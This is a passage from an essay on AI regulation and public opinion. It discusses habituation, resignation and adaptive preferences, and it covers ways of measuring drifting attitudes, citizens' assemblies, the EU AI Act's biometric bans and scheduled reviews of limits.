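Driverless taxis may have won people over where chatbots haven't because people mainly fear that a driverless car will crash, and anyone who lives among these cars can see whether they do. The main fears about chatbots concern jobs, other people's minds and the intentions of companies, and someone can use a chatbot for years and still have all of these fears. If so, experience reduces concern mostly where it gives people information about what they feared. This is a guess from a few cases, but a randomized study could test it. A city could offer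 free rides to a random half of the residents who had never taken a driverless taxi, then compare their opinions with those of the other half a few months later.

### Use without approval

In two surveys a month apart, 65% of adults used AI every week and 52% were mainly concerned about it. At least 17% of adults must be in both groups (65 + 52 − 100), and about a third would be if use and concern were unrelated (0.65 × 0.52). These estimates are rough because they combine separate surveys, but the overlap must be large.

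In 2015, Joseph Turow and colleagues measured whether people were resigned to having little control over what marketers could learn about them online. At separate points in an interview, they asked people whether they agreed that they wanted this control and that they had come to accept having little of it. People who agreed with both statements counted as resigned. This distinguishes resignation from indifference and hope, because someone who had stopped caring would reject the first statement and someone who still hoped to gain control would reject the second. Resignation was more common among people who knew more about what marketers could do with their data, so it isn't simply ignorance.

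Draper and Turow later argued that companies cultivate the feeling. They describe tactics including soothing language, jargon, and misleading names, such as calling a document a "privacy policy" when it mainly explains how the company will share people's data. Each tactic makes it harder for customers to work out what is happening, and those who have tried and failed a few times will stop trying.

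In *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017), Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable report on focus groups with members of the public and interviews with activists in Britain, held after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Focus group participants were uneasy about the collection of their data, but they didn't understand it well, felt they couldn't control it, and found it hard to picture a society that worked differently. Dencik and Cable call this condition "surveillance realism", after the theorist Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that there is no alternative to capitalism. There had been little public protest against the surveillance, which politicians could easily have read as consent.

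Surveillance realism differs slightly from Turow's resignation because someone experiencing it may no longer have a definite alternative in mind, and so has little to ask for. In that respect it resembles a shifted baseline, except that the person still feels uneasy.

These two ideas only partly explain why people use chatbots. In the Elon survey, most users of every chatbot except Microsoft's Copilot used it mainly for personal purposes, and just 6% of ChatGPT's users used it only for business. Personal use, such as asking about a recipe, is voluntary, and most users reported benefits. The simpler explanation is that people find AI useful for themselves but think it is bad for society, much as someone might drive to work every day and worry about traffic fumes. Some may also feel that they would fall behind if they stopped while everyone else carried on, like the students who used TikTok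 but would have paid to be rid of it.

Resignation fits better where others use AI on people who have no obvious way to decline. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 53% of Americans thought they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider used AI in their care, and only 17% thought they had a good deal of say (Pew Research Center). Many would like more. Pew's figures don't show how many people are resigned in Turow's sense, which means feeling powerless, wanting more say and having come to accept the situation, because people who feel powerless could be angry rather than accepting.

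Some signs suggest that Americans are not resigned about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Turow's respondents also supported regulation, though they were resigned about their data. People can think it pointless to resist on their own, by changing settings or objecting at doctor's appointments, and still want the government to act for them.

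## Whether regulators can rely on public concern, and what can supplement it

Castro thinks poll numbers should not drive policy, and Hartzog and colleagues think people can get used to almost any intrusion. They want opposite policies, but both give regulators a reason to set public opinion aside. Early concern should count for little if Castro is right that it will fade, and later acceptance should count for little if Hartzog and colleagues are right that exposure produced it.

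A regulator who relied only on Castro's argument would ignore the public's objections, and one who relied only on Hartzog's would ignore its later approval. A government that used whichever argument suited it could always dismiss public opinion. For example, it could dismiss protests against police cameras in 2026 as fear of the unfamiliar, then dismiss residents' support for them in 2036 as conditioning if it wanted to remove them.

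Both arguments also depend on facts that someone has to establish case by case. Concern about genetically modified food lasted in Europe, and people probably came to accept IVF more because it produced healthy babies than because of habituation. Even when people are certain to stop minding something, they may be right to mind it now, just as police should pursue burglars even though most victims eventually get over a burglary.

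### Concern as a claim to be heard

Surveys of public concern can roughly indicate harm, and habituation makes them less accurate. But people who object to something are also asking their government to act, and it can't dismiss their request just because surveys are a poor measure of harm. Voters who know little about tax policy still get a vote. The many Americans who want to be told when AI schedules a medical appointment presumably think they are entitled to know, and a regulator who disagrees should explain why.

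People are also entitled to change their values. Many who once thought contraception immoral came to accept it, and they could fairly resent an official who kept counting their first opinion because they formed it before they had any experience of contraception. First opinions are also shaped by influences such as films, headlines or a bad experience with an earlier technology.

Regulators can hear the public's views without adopting them, and a majority can't waive other people's rights. Most Londoners support police face recognition, but their support doesn't settle what the police owe people the cameras wrongly identified.

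### "People will get used to it"

The prediction that concern will fade is a stock argument in debates about technology. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and the science and technology scholar Arie Rip named it "the habituation argument" in a 2007 analysis of how people argue about nanotechnology and other new fields. People who make this argument concede that a technology conflicts with present morals, but expect morals to adapt once people know the technology better. They usually cite precedents such as trains, contraceptives and IVF.

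Opponents respond with the opposite argument, the argument from moral corruption. They grant that a brain implant for paralyzed patients would be good, but expect it to lead to implants for entertainment or mind control. Swierstra and Rip observe that both arguments tend to appear late in a debate, after arguments about benefits and risks have failed to settle it. By then both sides agree that the technology will change people's morals but disagree about whether the change will be an improvement.

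The habituation argument has a gap, because people's later acceptance of something shows that it is acceptable only if their later judgment is better informed. Later judgment of IVF was better informed, but later judgment of software that secretly rewrites messages wouldn't be, because people would have learned nothing about it. Promoters can also use the argument as a plan, waiting out criticism until people are used to the product.

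Swierstra and Rip also give a reason to take early outrage seriously. They distinguish "cold" morality, the rules people follow without noticing, from "hot" ethics, in which a conflict forces people to state those rules and argue about them. Few people had considered whether a friend's condolence note should be in the friend's own words until software could write one. If the outrage soon fades, that may be the only time people state the rule, so a regulator should record what they say.

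### Preferences that adapt

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. He discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wants change without its noticing, whereas a Stoic might decide to want less, and a resigned fox would still want the grapes.

Elster's account of sour grapes suggests a test, which is to put the grapes within reach. A fox that had only adapted to going without them would want them again, while one that had tasted and disliked them would still leave them alone. Suppose an employer runs all staff email through software that makes it more polite, and after two years most staff say they like it. The employer could offer everyone a month without the software, with no effect on their standing. If many people kept it off afterward,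 their earlier approval was probably an adaptation. If they turned it back on, that would be better evidence of acceptance, although some might do so only because they had lost the habit of writing tactfully.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave a harsher example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of southern India were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about this until they learned from a government program that life could be different. A survey taken before the program would have found little concern about these conditions.

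Nussbaum doesn't think all adaptation is bad. Someone who gives up a childhood dream of singing opera may be better off for it. She distinguishes the harmless cases with a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including being healthy and taking part in political decisions. A preference deserves less weight when people formed it because they lacked something on the list.

A regulator could draw up a similar minimum for AI mediation. It might include being able to find out whether software has rewritten a message, and to refuse a face scan without losing the service. One objection is that whoever writes the list may override people who understand their own lives better. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities, which people are free not to use. For example, someone with a right to see the original message could still prefer the polished one.

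### The Collingridge dilemma

Orben cites David Collingridge on how hard it is to control a technology once its bad effects are visible, but Collingridge also described the opposite difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Facebook's users were in a similar position in 2006, when they protested about exposure rather than compulsive use.

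When a practice is new, people judge it from a reference point it hasn't yet shifted, but they know little about its effects. After living with it for ten years they know more, but their reference point may have shifted. Because early and late surveys have these different faults, a regulator needs both.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will go wrong. For AI mediation, that could mean keeping a non-AI alternative available. An airport can abandon face checks within weeks only if it has kept its document desks and the staff to run them. Keeping them costs money every year, though, and managers will want to close the desks if hardly anyone uses them.

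### The reversal test and rewritten messages

Status quo bias, which may have helped win over drivers in Gothenburg, can also make people reject something merely because it is new. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a general test for this bias in *The Reversal Test*, which defends the genetic enhancement of intelligence.

In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it is unlikely that most people in each happened to start with the service that suited them.

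The test applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether reducing it would be bad too. Anyone who answers yes has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most quantities could take many values, and only a few of those can be best, so it would be surprising if the present one were among them by luck. If the person can't explain why the present level is better, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

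Suppose, with invented numbers, that software now automatically rewrites 10% of the words in personal messages, and a phone company plans a default setting that would raise this to 40%. Someone who objects to the increase should also consider a drop to zero, which would mean no spelling correction, suggested phrases or translation. If they would welcome that, they pass the test immediately, because they consistently want less rewriting.

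Someone who dislikes both changes needs a reason, and there are several to try:

- There may be a natural stopping point. Correcting a spelling preserves the sender's words, while rewriting a sentence replaces them. This is a good reason, but it may also condemn some of today's 10%, such as replies that the software suggests in full.
- The change itself may be costly. People would have to relearn how to read one another, because a graceful apology would no longer show that the sender had made an effort. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments of this kind, but point out that such costs come once while benefits can continue.
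- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. A vague sense that something could go wrong isn't enough, since things could also go unexpectedly well.
- Long adaptation may have found the best level, as evolution probably has for the size of the human heart. This can't help here, because the present amount of rewriting is only a few years old.

The test exposes complacent acceptance as well as reflexive alarm, so it is also useful after people have got used to something. If the phone company succeeds, a regulator could return in ten years and ask about going from 40% to 60% or back to 10%. People who rejected both would have to explain why 40% was now ideal, when many of them had once thought the same about 10%.

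The test gives a less definite result for a large change than for a small one, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a real optimum. It also covers only consequences. Someone who says that a company must not change their words without asking objects to the lack of consent, and would object just as much at a level of 5%.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" for people who object that change itself does harm. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and people start to become more intelligent than they were before it came. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this, so the higher intelligence can't be so bad.

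The same thought experiment gives a less clear answer when applied to messages. Suppose a fault in phone keyboards makes everyone sound curt, and companies add software that softens each message by the same amount. When they repair the fault, messages become warmer than they ever were. Nobody would want the fault back, but many people would want to remove the software, which is not an option with the permanent gene therapy. They apparently object to who chose the words, and the tone has little to do with it. A survey that asked only whether messages had become too polite would miss this objection.

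### Measures that drift less

No survey method can hold people's standards still, but several make it easier to see when they have moved.

The simplest approach is to keep the wording of survey questions fixed. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, has kept many questions word for word, including whether a communist should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community. But words change their meaning even when the question stays the same. "Communist" means something different to respondents today than it did in 1972, and the meaning of "AI" has changed much faster. A question about a shop camera that compares customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves should keep its meaning longer than a question about "AI in daily life".

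Anchoring vignettes adjust for changes in how people use a rating scale. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. All respondents also rated the same short stories about imaginary people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the stories, Mexico ranked above China.

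The same method could compare years instead of countries. In this invented example, people rate intrusion from 0 to 10.

| What people rate | In 2026 | In 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance in their own daily life | 5 | 5 |
| Story: a shop checks every customer's face | 7 | 4 |
| Their own daily life in 2026, remembered | | 2 |

Respondents rate the intrusion in their own lives at 5 in both years, but that is lower than their rating of the shop in 2026 and higher than it in 2032. Either their lives have come to involve more intrusion or they have become more tolerant of shops that scan faces, and a regulator who saw only the unchanged 5 would miss both possibilities. A regulator also can't tell from vignettes whether people are just using the numbers differently or now sincerely think such a shop is less intrusive.

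The last row comes from research on "response shift", a change in the standard people use to rate themselves. George Howard and colleagues (1979) studied a training course that was supposed to make participants less dogmatic. Participants' self-ratings from before and after seemed to show that it had made them more dogmatic. They explained that the course had taught them how dogmatic they had been at the start. Researchers now often ask patients after treatment to re-rate how they were before it. In the invented example, the remembered rating of 2 suggests that, by people's present standard, intrusion has risen three points.

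Remembered ratings can be inaccurate. In Stockholm, many people apparently forgot that they had once opposed the congestion charge. Respondents may also assume that things have got worse and so remember the past as better than it was. A remembered rating is most useful alongside one made at the time, since the difference between them gives some idea of how far the standard has moved.

A regulator can also compare people who are new to a practice with people who have lived with it for years. *New Yorkers Commute More Everywhere* (Simonsohn, 2006) found that Americans who moved from cities with long commutes chose longer commutes in their new cities than other newcomers did. When they later moved house within the new city, they tended to shorten their commutes, undoing the difference. They had at first judged commutes by what they were used to in their old city, and this effect faded. Researchers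 could survey people who move to Croydon, where the police have fixed cameras, after one month and again after three years. But people who hate surveillance may avoid such places, and newcomers differ from long-term residents in what they know as well as in what they are used to.

Finally, a regulator can measure harm without asking anyone's opinion. In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search for faces in recorded images. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. An opinion survey could not have revealed these differences. But tests and counts detect only the harms that somebody has thought to define. They are most informative alongside a survey of newcomers, because the two together can help distinguish habituation from real improvement.

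### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

Regulators can also respond to uninformed or drifting opinion by giving a small group of citizens time, evidence and access to experts before asking what they think. A citizens' jury or assembly usually ends with recommendations. A deliberative poll recruits a larger random sample and asks the same questions before and after the discussion.

*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes one such group, which the Ada Lovelace Institute convened on face recognition and similar technologies. Fifty people from around Bristol and Manchester spent 60 hours on the subject between February and October 2020, first in person and then online. They heard from police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. The institute chose members who varied in their attitudes to data, among other things, and did not aim for a statistical sample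 of the country.

The Council produced 30 recommendations, which Peppin presents as a range of conclusions rather than a consensus. Members wanted a new law with an annual review, an independent body with real powers, and no large-scale use of biometrics until the law was in place. Most saw little wrong with unlocking a phone by face, but they thought harmless uses could make later, more controversial ones easier to introduce, much as the theory of privacy nicks predicts.

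Sixty hours didn't make the members technical experts, and citizens are better placed to say which errors matter than to set a numerical limit on them. They recommended 99% accuracy in police use. If that meant the system should handle 99% of scanned faces correctly, it would have allowed far more false alarms than London's police cameras now produce.

The Council had some influence on policy. In November 2022 the ICO presented its plans for guidance on biometrics to 30 of the members, and it later said they had helped it frame what the law expects of organizations, according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). Members were pleased but thought guidance was too weak, and 25 of 29 said binding rules mattered more. After two more years of living with biometrics, members still worried about consent, and some feared that people would have fewer real chances to refuse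 as the technology spread. They wanted a new law, but in 2025 Britain still relied on a patchwork of legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

A more recent American exercise had even less visible effect. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covered software that makes or shapes decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. Control groups matter because opinion can shift with the news during any study. With 52 people in the Colorado group, percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only a very large change of opinion would stand out.

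That same month, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, called together a group of experts to repair the law behind closed doors (TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*). A federal lawsuit and a presidential order critical of such laws also put pressure on the state (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)). On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a narrower replacement that focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It is due to take effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). No public account of the new law seems to credit the citizens' deliberation.

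Some evidence suggests that deliberation can change people's views of AI. In a forum about chatbots organized with Meta, people who had never used one were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after discussion because both groups moved toward each other. If the gaps had come entirely from habituation, a few hours of discussion should not have reduced them much. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that American and Indian participants in a later forum on AI agents were cautious about high-stakes uses but open to them with safeguards.

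Participants may also influence one another's opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion then shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This is mildly reassuring because good reasons seem to have some influence, but a group with a few persuasive enthusiasts might reach a different conclusion from one without them.

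It is also hard to recruit people who represent the public. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), people on the right of the political scale made up 11.2% of those who answered but only 6.8% of those who volunteered. The organizers weighted the final draw to correct for such gaps, which raised the share to 8.1%, but they could not correct for the nine in ten who never replied.

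The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. Its members also asked that everyone stay free to choose whether to use AI, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives open.

Deliberation is better at correcting ignorance than at correcting a shifted baseline. Participants judge a practice by what is normal in their own time, and an expert can describe life before it began but can't make them feel what it was like to live without it. A regulator might therefore reconvene the same people, as the ICO did, and show them what they said the first time.

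### Limits fixed in advance

A legal limit need not depend on what people currently expect. The European Union's AI Act has banned several biometric practices since February 2025. Companies may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. With narrow exceptions, nobody may use biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

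The act also bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. London's routine scans of shopping streets would be hard to fit within those exceptions.

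The main advantage of these bans over the American test of reasonable expectations is that they don't weaken if Europeans get used to face scanners. But public standards can still drift for practices just outside the bans. Software that infers a worker's mood from the text of an email falls outside the emotion ban because text is not biometric data. The ban stops a call center from tracking its employees' emotions by voice, but not its customers'. Police who search recorded footage also face looser rules than those who scan a crowd live.

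Hartzog and colleagues also favor bans. They reject the softer approaches of tying the law to people's expectations and trying to write general rules that will suit any future technology. They also want rules about design and laws that address effects on groups. They argue that most privacy law encourages people to consider only what they themselves stand to lose, and so ignores how one person's choice affects others. For example, a shopper who agrees to face scans for a discount helps make the system profitable, and other shoppers may later be unable to find a store without it.

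A design rule might require camera glasses to stop recording whenever something covers their warning light. This rule protects bystanders who have stopped noticing the glasses as well as those who still mind them. But it depends on hardware that resists tampering, and hobbyists already know how to disable the light.

American courts have sometimes tried to keep an older reference point. The law professor Orin Kerr calls this "equilibrium adjustment". When a new tool gives the police much more power, judges strengthen protection to restore the earlier balance. Hartzog and colleagues think this can't work under present law, because small intrusions are never large enough for a court to act. Equilibrium adjustment also requires judges to decide which year's balance to restore.

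### Scheduled review

Lawmakers can also set a date for reviewing a limit. The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 banned the creation of embryos for research and provided for a reassessment after five years to see whether moral views had changed. The ban was still in force more than 15 years later. The EU's AI Act combines a list of prohibited practices with a requirement that the European Commission assess every year whether the list needs changing.

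The effect of a ban depends a lot on what happens to it if nobody acts. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras ended automatically in 2023, whereas the Dutch ban continued unless somebody changed it. This default favors those who want to use the technology if the ban expires automatically, and their opponents if it renews.

Shifting baselines make review less reliable if reviewers simply ask whether the public still minds, because exposure may have changed the answer. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by specifying at the start what evidence would justify relaxing the limit, such as an error rate or the results of supervised trials. They could also keep the original survey, with its exact wording, so that later reviewers know what people wanted before they got used to AI mediation.

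### When a fixed limit preserves a mistaken fear

Limits that are hard to loosen as people get used to a technology are also hard to revise as people learn more about it. American research on IVF is an example. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it. In 1979 the board concluded that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse the following year and never replaced it. With nobody to give approval, the rule blocked funding until Congress removed it in 1993. By then, American clinics had been delivering IVF babies for more than ten years without federally funded research to guide them.

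A regulator with weak evidence can justify a short ban more easily than a long one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practice would bring benefits worth 1 a year if it is harmless, but do lasting harm worth 50 if it isn't. A five-year ban risks losing benefits worth 5, so it is justified if the chance of harm is above 5 in 55, or about 9%. A 30-year ban risks losing benefits worth 30, so the chance of harm would have to be above 30 in 80, or 37.5%.

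Reviewing a ban after five years assumes that the regulator will know by then whether the public's fear was right. A complete ban makes that less likely, because nobody in the country gains experience of the practice. Regulators may be able to learn from countries that allowed it, or permit small trials with volunteers who can leave. Trials would expose a few people to the possible harm, but without evidence from trials or other countries, the reviewers would have little to consider except the opinions that led to the ban.
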